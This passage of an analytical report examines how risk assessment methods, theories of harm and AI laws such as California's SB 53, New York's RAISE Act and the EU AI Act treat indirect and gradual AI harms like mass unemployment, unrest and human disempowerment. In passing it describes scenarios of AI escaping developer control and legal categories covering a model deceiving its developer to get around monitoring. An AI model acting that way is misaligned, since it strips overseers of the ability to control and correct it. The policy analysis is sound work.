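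next year's *u* = 1 + (0.75 + *f*) × this year's *u*

| Feedback from unrest (*f*) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 | Settles at 4 |
| Moderate (0.15) | 1.0 | 1.9 | 6.5 | Settles at 10 |
| Strong (0.25) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | Keeps rising |

After one year, all three countries look the same. After two years, they differ by at most a quarter of a percentage point, which a government could easily miss in its statistics. Yet the first country is heading for a manageable problem, while in the third the unrest destroys jobs as fast as people find new ones. The equation would eventually stop applying there, because unemployment can't rise forever. A model that covered only one year would not show this difference between the countries.

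This method outputs a path for unemployment, so the analyst needs a further rule for when a government breaks down. A single run produces one future without a probability, although the analyst can repeat it with many values of *f*. The value of *f* is very hard to know in advance, and a small change in it can determine whether the country recovers.

### Working from both ends

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries combine several of these techniques in probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a procedure for AI, with a spreadsheet to guide assessors. The spreadsheet was in initial user testing at publication.

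In their procedure, a pathway starts with a "source aspect", which is something about the AI system: a capability, specialist knowledge, or an affordance such as access to the internet. It ends with a "terminal aspect", the part of society or nature that suffers the harm. There is a hazard next to each end and any number of steps between them. For the political case, an assessor might enter the following:

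- **Source aspect:** the ability to plan and carry out office work
- **Hazard near the source:** firms replace people faster than those people can find other jobs
- **Steps:** mass unemployment, then protests
- **Hazard near the end:** the police and army stop obeying the government
- **Terminal aspect:** society's infrastructure and institutions

A pathway model has room for two hazards, so the assessor can include both the AI capability and a dangerous state of the country, whereas Chin's geopolitical entry had room for only one.

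Assessors trace the pathway both forward from the AI capability and backward from a breakdown. They might follow it forward as far as unemployment and stop there because the political consequences are outside their expertise. When they work backward, they might find that unpaid soldiers matter more than the number of protesters, a factor they would probably have missed by starting from an AI model. If the two searches do not meet, either a step is missing or the pathway does not exist.

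Wisakanto and colleagues also list "propagation operators", ways a risk can grow or change as it spreads. In one of their examples, an AI system makes biased medical diagnoses. The harm accumulates as doctors use the system more, spreads because other hospitals use similar models, and becomes harder to undo as medical practice adapts to the technology. The second mechanism, correlation, would matter for unemployment too. If many firms buy similar AI systems, they may dismiss the same kinds of workers at the same time, leaving those workers without similar jobs to move to.

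Everything after the dismissals falls under what Wisakanto and colleagues call "societal diffusion". It is the last of four domains, after the internal workings of an AI system, its interactions with other systems, and its interactions with its surroundings. Only the more demanding versions of their procedure include propagation operators and second-order effects, so an assessor short of time could leave out the steps that make this case indirect.

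In the procedure Murray and colleagues describe, the suggested way to calculate likelihood is to multiply three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. However, AI can cause unemployment without anyone misusing it. The assessor could replace "misuses" with "widely uses", but the third factor would then have to cover unemployment, protests and breakdown all at once.

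Wisakanto and colleagues ask for estimates in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because exact probabilities would be misleading for unprecedented events. They would rather assess a wide range of risks roughly than a narrow range precisely. With bands this wide, the difference between 0.6% and 1.2% hardly matters. But the uncertainty grows with each step in a pathway. If an assessor can only place the probability of each of three steps between 0.1 and 1, the probability of all three could be anywhere from 0.001 to 1.

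### What tests of the AI can contribute

Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. A test could show that an AI system handles insurance claims as well as a trained clerk. The result would help estimate how many clerks might lose their jobs, though that number would also depend on firms' costs and labor laws. It would not help estimate the later steps in the pathway, which depend on how people and governments respond.

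Even after AI is tested, the risk of breakdown might remain very uncertain. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, the last two steps together had an average probability of 0.04. If tests of AI established that the chance of mass unemployment was exactly 0.3, but the 0.04 could be four times too high or too low, the risk of breakdown would be anywhere between 0.3% and 4.8%. Better tests of AI would not narrow that range.

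Wisakanto and colleagues likewise argue that, across their four domains, warning signs become harder to detect and meaningful tests harder to run as a risk moves from inside an AI system out into society. For the societal steps, they expect assessors to rely mostly on structured expert judgment, using evidence such as historical parallels. Past recessions are an obvious but imperfect parallel for AI-driven unemployment. Workers in a recession can often expect their jobs to come back, which may be one reason they tolerate being out of work.

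The weakness of this evidence may be a reason not to use numbers at all. Touzet and colleagues explain that the US Navy's submarine safety program excludes estimated probabilities when it certifies submarines, because it requires evidence that someone can verify. They also warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially when the numbers look precise.

They still favor at least some quantification because it makes it easier to compare scenarios, find the steps where AI adds most to the risk, decide what to study next, and state how confident an estimate is. Their historical example is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that traditional safety analysis had struggled to predict. Probabilistic methods were better suited to that kind of accident and became more influential afterward. The comparison supports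 modeling how failures combine more than it supports putting numbers on them, because nuclear engineers have failure records for pumps and valves, while no such records exist for governments.

Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that cybercrime damages will increase tenfold and they stay the same, its makers have to find out why, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is much harder to refute. Political breakdown is too rare for this kind of check, but some of the steps leading to it are common enough. For example, an analyst could forecast how many of 20 countries will have large protests over job losses within two years, then compare the forecast with the actual number.

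Estimating the probability of each step can also reveal disagreements that an overall rating hides. Imagine two analysts who both call the risk of breakdown "serious" and put it at 1.2%. One thinks that mass unemployment would almost certainly lead to unrest (0.8) but that unrest would rarely bring down the government (0.05). The other thinks unrest is unlikely (0.05) but would usually bring the government down (0.8). The first should look for ways to help governments survive unrest, because preventing it will be difficult. The second has more reason to spend money on unemployment benefits.

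## Harms that are states rather than events

A political breakdown could be an event, such as a government falling on a particular day, or a lasting condition, such as a period of years when nobody can govern, which has only an approximate start. A lasting loss of human control to AI would probably be more like the second, which makes it hard to describe in terms designed for events.

Chin's direct risks can lack an event, so the problem is not limited to second-order risks such as Chin's geopolitical risk, whose event is hard to name.

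### Direct risks without an event

In Chin's environmental entry, the event is the growing use of carbon-intensive energy. This is a process, and Chin writes that "there is no single event that triggers the harm", because it builds up continuously. If a data center runs on gas-fired electricity for ten years, the last ton of carbon does about as much damage as the first, so no day in those ten years stands out as the event.

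Chin's entry for gradual loss of control has the same problem. The event is AI displacing human labor, which would happen over years or decades as firms automate a few jobs at a time. The consequence, people's loss of autonomy, would be just as slow.

Second-order effects, on the other hand, can have precise dates. All four combinations are possible:

| | Clear event | No clear event |
|---|---|---|
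| First-order | Someone releases a pathogen designed with AI | Data centers add to carbon emissions |
| Second-order | Workers who lost their jobs to AI storm a parliament | Politicians gradually stop listening to citizens whose work nobody needs |

A harm's order, which depends on whether it comes about through people's reactions, is therefore separate from whether it has a clear event, which depends on how the harm is spread over time. Indirect effects may tend to lack a clear event because they usually involve many people's decisions.

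The causal chain can also lack a distinct event at different points. In the geopolitical case, analysts struggle to name the trigger but would recognize the war at once. In gradual loss of control, they could not assign a date to the harm itself.

### With and without a critical event

Chin's account of gradual loss of control combines two scenarios that differ in whether a critical event occurs. The general description ends in a critical event and matches the scenario that Kasirzadeh (2024) defends in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The flowchart follows *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), whose scenario has no critical event.

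Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh uses it to argue against the common assumption that an existential catastrophe must be sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, uses "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", and not for several events that are bad only when added together.

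Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and democracies spy on their citizens much as authoritarian states do. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society would presumably have been more likely to recover from the same attack.

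This catastrophe happened on a specific date, but much of the harm came earlier, including the harm to people who lost their jobs in the 2030s.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a different mechanism. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has good reason to educate and listen to them. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens. Something similar has happened in "rentier states", which have less reason to listen to their citizens because they live off revenue such as oil money.

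Such a state can arise without anyone planning it, since each firm that replaces its staff with AI may only be keeping up with its competitors. Attempts to repair the damage in one area can also move it to another. For example, if a government taxes AI profits to support people without jobs, those people become more dependent on a government that needs them less.

Tension between two powers follows yet another pattern, because it is dangerous mainly for what it may set off. One way to tell the three patterns apart is to ask what happens if no triggering event ever comes:

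- **Tension between states:** it may ease after some years, having caused worry and extra military spending but no war.
- **Accumulating disruptions:** the world of 2040 still has mass unemployment and pervasive surveillance, but it has not collapsed and might recover.
- **Gradual disempowerment:** people still lose control, since the process never needed a trigger.

An analyst who recorded only dramatic events would therefore notice the war and the blackouts but could miss the loss of control completely.

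*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws separate chains for outcomes that pass through a catastrophe and outcomes that do not. In the first chain, an AI-related danger has real-world effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, and a global catastrophe follows. The outcome is existential if society then fails to preserve or recover what it needs. The second chain leads to disempowerment, which "need not begin with an acute disaster". People hand over important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence, and then lose any realistic means of getting it back.

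They also show that an estimate of existential risk has to include both routes:

existential risk = chance of an existential outcome with a catastrophe + chance of one without a catastrophe

As an example with invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance of a global AI catastrophe this century and a 20% chance that such a catastrophe leads to an existential outcome. The existential risk from that route is 10% × 20% = 2%. If there is also a 3% chance that people permanently lose control without any such catastrophe, the total is 5%. Someone who modeled only catastrophes would report 2%, which amounts to assuming that the second route has zero probability.

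In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that society would slide towards catastrophe so quietly. Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. use only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out the conflict and organized opposition that could slow it down. People respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, so fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

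Jedlička makes a good objection to the idea that nothing dramatic would happen along the way, but slightly overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, though they think it may fail or backfire, and Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. If Jedlička is right, there would be general strikes, contested elections and perhaps riots while people were losing control. Historians could date these events, but they would be reactions to the loss of control, which would still have no date.

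### State-based and event-based accounts of harm

Philosophers also disagree about whether a harm is a state or an event. *In Defense of the State-Based Account of Harming* (Lee 2017) describes the dominant view as being that to harm someone is to cause them to be in a harmed state. *The Metaphysics of Harm* (Hanser 2008) rejects this view and holds that to suffer harm is to undergo an event, namely losing a basic good or being prevented from receiving one. If someone is blinded in an accident, the harm is being blind on a state-based account and losing their sight on Hanser's.

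Judith Jarvis Thomson criticized Hanser's account and defended the state-based approach in *More on the Metaphysics of Harm* (2011). *A Simple Analysis of Harm* includes Thomson among the philosophers who hold that an event harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone's condition harmful. On the counterfactual comparative view, an event harms someone if they would have been better off had it not occurred. *What it means for an event to harm* instead compares people with how they were before the event, and leaves open whether suffering harm is a state or an event. On a non-comparative view, people suffer harm if they are badly off, regardless of how they would otherwise have been.

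Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* counts someone as harmed if they are either worse off or badly off. Unruh combines the tests so that two cases both count as harm. In one, based on Thomson's example of paraplegia caused by a gene, a person is badly off from the start and so has not become worse off. In the other, based on Hanser's example of a Nobel Prize winner, a person's condition declines without becoming bad.

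These differences matter a great deal for a loss of autonomy that lasts for generations. Suppose people lose most of their control over government between 2026 and 2050 and never regain it. Ana is an adult in 2026, and Ben is born in 2050.

| Account | Is Ana harmed? | Is Ben harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Event-based (Hanser) | Yes, as she loses control | Only if something prevents him from receiving control |
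| Worse off than before | Yes | No, because he never had more control |
| Worse off than otherwise | Yes, if she would have been better off without the loss | Yes, if he would have been better off without it |
| Badly off | Yes, once she has too little control | Yes, for as long as he has too little |

If the loss is permanent, almost everyone it affects will be in Ben's position, so comparing each person with their own past would miss most of the harm. Hanser's account can include Ben, because it also counts being prevented from receiving a good as a harm, but someone then has to identify what prevents him. It is simpler to say that Ben is badly off because he has no say in how he is governed.

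Another problem for the counterfactual view is that if AI had developed differently, Ben's parents might never have met, so there may be no alternative world in which he exists and is better off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) discusses it as one of five serious objections.

Pre-emption, another of the five, also applies to Ana's case. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with AI, but if it had refused, a competitor would have taken over its business and done the same. Ana would have been no better off, so on the counterfactual view the bank's decision did not harm her. The same could be true of each of the thousands of decisions that took away her control, even though together they clearly harmed her. An analyst can avoid this problem by asking what would have happened without the whole process, but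 then has to decide which decisions belong to it.

Lee argues that Hanser's account is at best a version of the state-based one, because an event counts as suffering harm only if it leaves the person in a harmed state. Whether or not Lee is right, risk analysts in practice also have to define the harmed state before they can identify the event. When AI takes over a tax office, for example, they can't tell whether citizens have lost meaningful control without first deciding how much control citizens need, even if they call the loss an event.

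### When a loss of control becomes a catastrophe

Suppose researchers agree on an index of human control from 0 to 100. It might combine how often officials overrule AI recommendations, whether elections change policy, and whether people could still run essential services without AI. Suppose the index is 60 in 2026 and falls by 2 points a year.

| Threshold for a catastrophe | Year the index reaches it | Has a catastrophe happened by 2040? |
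|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2031 | Yes |
| 40 | 2036 | Yes |
| 30 | 2041 | No |

The forecast "a catastrophe by 2040" is true under two of the thresholds and false under the third. Analysts using different thresholds could agree on the index's value in every year, including 32 in 2040, so better data would not settle their disagreement.

The choice of threshold matters much less for a sudden loss. If the index stayed at 60 until a coup in 2035 cut it to 20, all three thresholds would date the catastrophe to 2035. This may be why people who mostly study attacks and accidents don't worry much about thresholds. In a steady decline, moving the threshold by 10 points changes the date by five years if the index falls by 2 points a year, and by 20 years if it falls by half a point a year.

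The harm arguably begins before the index reaches the threshold, because people already lose some control in 2026, years before anyone would call it a catastrophe. Measurement error also makes the threshold date uncertain. If the index could be wrong by 4 points either way, the date for a threshold of 40 could be anywhere from 2034 to 2038.

Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 but set no universal threshold, and they leave open how influence is distributed among people. The distribution could matter as much as the average. In the example, the index could reach 40 because everyone has lost a third of their control, or because a third of people have lost all of theirs and the rest none. Most people would consider the second case worse, at least for those who have lost all control.

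Some thresholds mark real changes in a system, not just analysts' choices. Kasirzadeh describes tipping points at which a system's behavior changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. Suppose that once the index falls below 36, too few officials know how to run essential services without AI, and people can no longer take control back. Then 2038 would be important whatever threshold analysts had chosen. But people might discover the tipping point only after passing it. Kasirzadeh suggests setting critical thresholds using risk assessments, historical trends, expert consensus and regular monitoring, but does not propose any values, and acknowledges that researchers still don't know which early warning signs to look for.

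### What to compare the loss with

By 2040, the index in the example has fallen 28 points from its 2026 level, to 32. Some of that decline could have causes other than AI. If the index would have fallen by half a point a year without AI, it would have reached 53, so AI accounts for 21 of the 28 points. Comparing 32 with 53 shows AI's contribution, but the 2040 level of 32 is the figure to use for judging whether people have enough control.

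Choosing a baseline is hardest when people lose control but become richer. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep substantial wealth but lose influence compared with AI systems, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could come with rapid economic growth, good public services and little crime, so many people might consider themselves better off than they are today.

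Kulveit and colleagues would still call this an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct the economy's resources to the ends they chose. Their judgment makes most sense when this outcome is compared with a future in which people have both the wealth and the control. Someone who compares it with a future without AI might consider it an improvement. That person could agree with Kulveit and colleagues on every fact about people's lives and still disagree about whether people have been harmed.

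Absolute disempowerment is easier to classify. People who can't afford food are badly off on almost any view, and probably worse off than before. Illness caused by hunger would be a harm even under the ISO safety definition, which does not mention loss of influence.

### Counting, duration and reversal

Suppose the index in the example falls from 41 to 39, rises back to 41 and then falls to 39 again. Counting each fall below a threshold of 40 would give two catastrophes, though most people would see one long crisis. An analyst could also count a separate loss for each country, or one each for the economy, culture and the state, the three areas that Kulveit and colleagues examine.

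*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* discusses a similar objection, that the counterfactual account implies many harms where there is only one. For catastrophic risk, the number of harms rarely matters. It would be more useful to report how many people have little control, how little they have, and for how long.

A measure of severity can include duration. If the index stays at 30 for two years, it accumulates 20 point-years below a threshold of 40, the same total as ten years at 38. Health statisticians do something similar when they add up the years that people live with a disability. But equal totals may not mean equal danger. A ruling group could get the chance to abolish elections during two years at 30, while voters might still be able to remove it if the index were at 38.

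The index can't show whether a loss is reversible. Two countries could both score 30 even if one still has independent courts and a way to replace its AI systems and the other has neither. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore separate a low level of agency, which describes the present, from a high probability of permanent loss, which is a judgment about the future. They also separate duration from recoverability. A collapse may last centuries and still be reversible, and failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

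If a catastrophe has to be permanent, people may not be able to confirm that one has happened. Suppose the index falls to 38 in 2037, and a mass movement then restores it to 60 by 2048. An analyst who defined a catastrophe as any value below 40 would have been right to report one in 2037, but an analyst who reported a permanent loss that year would have been wrong, even if the evidence at the time supported the claim.

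Jedlička thinks the future could branch or reverse in this way, and the history of political movements makes that plausible. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that protest and revolution could become much less effective if governments used AI to predict and prevent unrest. Both could be right at different stages. A movement might succeed when the index is at 50 but have little chance at 20, so there is reason to act well before anyone is sure that a catastrophe has begun.

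Governments can limit a harm of this kind without agreeing on a threshold for catastrophe. Chin's precedent for environmental risk is the damage to the ozone layer, which led governments to sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The protocol took effect in 1989. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible without having to decide when the loss of ozone had become a disaster. Limits on human disempowerment would be harder to write because nobody can measure control as easily as chemical production.

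### Counting a threshold crossing as an event

One way to fit such harms into the standard vocabulary is to use ISO 31000's broad definition of an event, which includes a change of circumstances. Under this definition, the crossing that occurs when the index falls from 41 to 39 is an event, and so is the displacement of labor by AI, even if it takes 20 years.

An analyst can then enter the crossing in a pathway model, estimate the chance that it will happen by a given date, and ask which safeguards would delay it. Forecasts also become testable. For example, "The index will be below 40 at the end of 2040" is either true or false, as long as people keep measuring the index the same way.

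But the crossing is an event only because someone chose the threshold. In the example, people lose 2 points of control each year from 2035 to 2037, so nothing special happens to them when the threshold is crossed in 2036. Calling the crossing an "event" may lead policymakers to think that they have until 2036 to act, or that there is little point in acting afterwards. It would be better to base the threshold on a tipping point where there is evidence of one. Otherwise, analysts should say that they chose the number and give the crossing dates for other thresholds as well.

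The alternative is to stop requiring a harm to be an event. Gipiškis, San Joaquin, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, define harm as "a negative event or negative social development" that entails damage or loss to people, property and the environment. They chose terms close to those in the EU's AI Act and consider this definition broad enough to cover all the systemic risks in the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI.

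With this definition, an analyst can call a gradual loss of autonomy a harm without having to assign it a date, which is more accurate than classifying a 20-year process as an event. The definition also makes clear that harm can be under way before any crisis.

The definition does not specify degree, however. Gipiškis and colleagues define risk as the probability of "an occurrence of harm" combined with its severity. If people are already losing control, the probability of that development is 100%, which is of little use to a policymaker. An estimate of how far it will go by a certain date would be more useful, so the analyst still needs an index and probably a threshold. Someone also has to decide which developments are negative, which can be hard, as it is for relative disempowerment.

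A "development" is also a change, so the definition fits the loss of control better than the condition that follows. If the index fell to 30 in 2041 and stayed there for a century, the development would end in 2041, but people born in 2100 would still have little say in their lives. Adding "or lasting state" to the definition would cover the harm to them.

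## What laws, safety frameworks and incident records count

Whether a law counts lasting states as harm can determine whether a company has to assess or report anything. People who write laws, company policies and incident databases all have to decide whether there must be a discrete event, how indirectly AI may cause the harm, and whether a lasting state can qualify.

To compare what laws, safety frameworks and incident records count, suppose firms in one country use AI to replace two million office workers over three years. Protests follow, and one night they turn into riots in which 60 people die and property worth $1.5 billion burns.

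### California's "single incident"

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term decides what the framework must cover. A catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable and material, and it has to meet four further conditions:

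1. The company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
2. More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injuries, or property losses would exceed $1 billion.
3. The harm would arise from a "single incident".
4. In that incident, the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

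The job losses fail the second condition because they don't kill or injure anyone or destroy property. They also fail the third because they are spread over thousands of firms and three years. The riots meet both, with 60 deaths and $1.5 billion in damage in one night. They fail only the fourth, because the model did nothing except office work. Deleting the words "single incident" from the law would therefore not make it cover the job losses or the riots.

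The law's definition mainly restricts how a causal chain starts and is much less strict about its length, so it is more open to indirect causes than it first appears. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and shuts down a foreign power grid. The foreign government takes this for a deliberate attack and fires missiles that kill 200 people. The deaths are second-order because they depend on the government's reaction, but they arguably arise from an incident in which a model evaded control. A court would have to decide how far "arising from" extends.

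A race between states has no such starting point, so the law doesn't cover the tension it causes. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which would probably rule out much of a national AI program.

According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. Suppose an AI agent steals $40 million from a different bank every month for 30 months, for a total of $1.2 billion. The draft would have counted this as one scheme. The enacted law does not define "incident", so the developer could argue that these were 30 incidents, each far below the damage threshold.

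SB 53 has a second category, the "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state within 15 days of discovering it. This includes loss of control of a model that causes a single death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, if that materially increases catastrophic risk. Such deception counts as an incident even if it harms nobody. The law has no category for harm that occurs without an event.

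### New York and the people in between

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, dealt with indirect causes more explicitly. It used the term "critical harm", which Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* summarizes as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". The harm had to result from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Hunton's summary mentions no single-incident condition.

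The bill had a special rule for harm caused by an "intervening human actor", such as a terrorist who uses a model. According to the New York State Senate's copies of the bill, the earliest version counted such harm only if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The version that passed was stricter, requiring that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm and that the person's conduct be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.

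This rule did not distinguish between people who use AI and people who react to its effects. A terrorist with a biological design tool and a rioter who has lost a job to AI are both intervening human actors, although only the rioter's harm is second-order under the reaction test. The foreseeability condition might have separated them in practice, since a developer can foresee that someone will misuse a pathogen design tool, but few people would call a riot the probable consequence of selling office software. But the question would not have come up, because a riot involves neither a weapon of mass destruction nor criminal conduct by a model.

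Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a near-complete rewrite. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her first proposal was almost identical to SB 53. According to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), she signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, and enforcement begins on January 1, 2027. The amended text on the New York State Senate's website uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds and three kinds of model behavior.

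The definitions no longer include the rule about intervening human actors. A separate provision now allows a large developer to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, which discusses the changes Hochul had agreed with legislators, Berman and Oberfield (2025) say this lets companies hedge about what they controlled and what third parties controlled.

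Under the old rule, a disaster could fall outside the definition because a human intermediary was involved. Such a disaster can now count, and the developer can still dispute the blame. This is better because a state needs to know that a model helped someone kill 60 people, even if the developer could not have prevented it.

New York also specifies that a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property, which excludes one of the quickest and most measurable second-order effects. If investors sold a company's stock after an AI accident and its value fell by $5 billion, none of that loss would count towards the $1 billion threshold.

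### Two definitions in the EU

One definition in the EU's AI Act does not require an event and another allows indirect causes, but each has its own condition that makes it hard to apply to the unemployment case.

The first is "systemic risk", which applies to general-purpose models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes its main elements as high-impact capabilities, effects across the EU market, and the spread of those effects along the value chain. The Act also refers to foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole". A society in which two million people have lost their jobs could therefore count as a systemic risk, even if no one can identify an event.

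Mass unemployment may not count as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act, because such a risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. If firms replaced their staff with older, cheaper models, just as many people would lose their jobs, but the risk would probably not be systemic. Hacker and colleagues see no reason why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should be systemic only when it comes from the most advanced systems, and their objection applies equally to unemployment.

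They trace the idea of systemic risk to finance, where scholars also disagree about events. One definition they quote starts with an event that "ignites a series of successive losses" along a chain of institutions. Another refers only to "breakdowns in an entire system". The first fits a bank run, and only the second leaves room for a slow decline. Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria of their own:

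- the scale and scope of the damage
- collective harm that is more than the sum of harms to individuals
- possible irreversibility
- complexity, such as connections that let a failure spread

None of these criteria requires a discrete event or an advanced model. Mass unemployment clearly meets the first. It arguably meets the second if it leads to unrest, because a breakdown of public order is a collective harm beyond the harm to two million individuals. The criteria are less precise than a computing threshold, though, so two regulators could disagree about the same case.

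Hacker and colleagues think the EU's Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The Digital Services Act lists four categories of systemic risk, including risks to civic discourse and elections, which can be lasting conditions. But its duties for these risks apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they don't cover an office tool that firms buy for internal use.

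The AI Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. A signatory could identify mass unemployment as one, but would have to argue that it met the Act's definition of systemic risk.

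The AI Act's second definition is of a "serious incident", an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to specified harms, including a person's death and serious harm to property. One death is enough, so the riots are easily severe enough, and in principle the deaths could count even though AI led to them only indirectly. But the definition also requires an incident or malfunction of the AI system. A system that processes invoices correctly has not malfunctioned, and its ordinary use is hardly an incident. If a faulty system had wrongly dismissed 10,000 people and they had rioted, there would be a much stronger case for counting the deaths.

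### What companies choose to track

SB 53 leaves large developers to set their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so much of its effect depends on the frameworks they write. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

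Stelling and colleagues scored most companies close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. The companies' frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN and cyber offense. Google DeepMind, for example, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. The scores cover only written commitments. A company could be studying unemployment without mentioning it in its framework, but outsiders could not hold it to that work.

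The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked a capability only if it had a plausible route to severe harm and OpenAI could measure it. The risk also had to be new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and the harm had to be "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

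The job losses could meet the severity test. If the two million workers earned $60,000 a year and stayed out of work, they would lose $120 billion in wages each year, or $240 billion in two years. But the job losses would fail the last test because unemployment builds gradually and governments can intervene. The riots are sudden, but 60 deaths are too few to meet the severity test.

However, the "irremediable" criterion would include some slow harms. If people permanently lost control of their governments over 30 years, the harm would qualify without any sudden event, because nobody could undo it. The criterion excludes slow harms that people can repair, which is a reasonable way to set priorities. A permanent loss of control would be more likely to fail the requirement that a harm be measurable, because no test of a single model could show how close a society was to it.

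### How wide the scope should be

There are good reasons to limit what developers have to assess. Before releasing a model, they can test whether it helps with a pathogen, but no test shows how many firms will use it to dismiss staff. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because companies used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Frameworks that also had to cover distrust and political instability would probably contain even more such words.

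Developers also have little control over the later steps, which depend on other firms and on governments.

The third reason is accountability. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so companies need to know in advance what would count as a violation. Under California's SB 53, state officials review the rules on which companies the law covers each year, and they must consider whether a company can tell beforehand that it is covered and whether outsiders can verify it. The review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

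A narrow scope also leaves some false statements uncovered. Both states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. A company that knowingly understated how many jobs its model could replace would not break that rule, though it might break others.

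The definitions also affect what evidence officials will have. From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, and New York must do the same from a year later. These summaries would contain nothing about unemployment even if it were the most serious harm AI was causing. Legislators who relied on them could conclude that the law already covered everything important.

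The arguments about control and accountability are strongest for penalties and much weaker for reporting requirements. Developers know which tasks their models can do and roughly which industries buy them. Requiring developers to report this would help governments prepare without making developers responsible for unemployment. States could therefore keep the narrow definition for penalties and collect information on a wider range of effects.

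California may be moving toward expanded incident reporting. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on it, among other measures (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state published a broad set of recommendations for AI safety legislation on November 18 (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

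Congress could prevent such changes. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. On November 19, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline that would keep state laws in force if they protect people more than the bill does. Under that outline, a state could still adopt a broader definition of what developers must report.

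### Events, issues and episodes in incident databases

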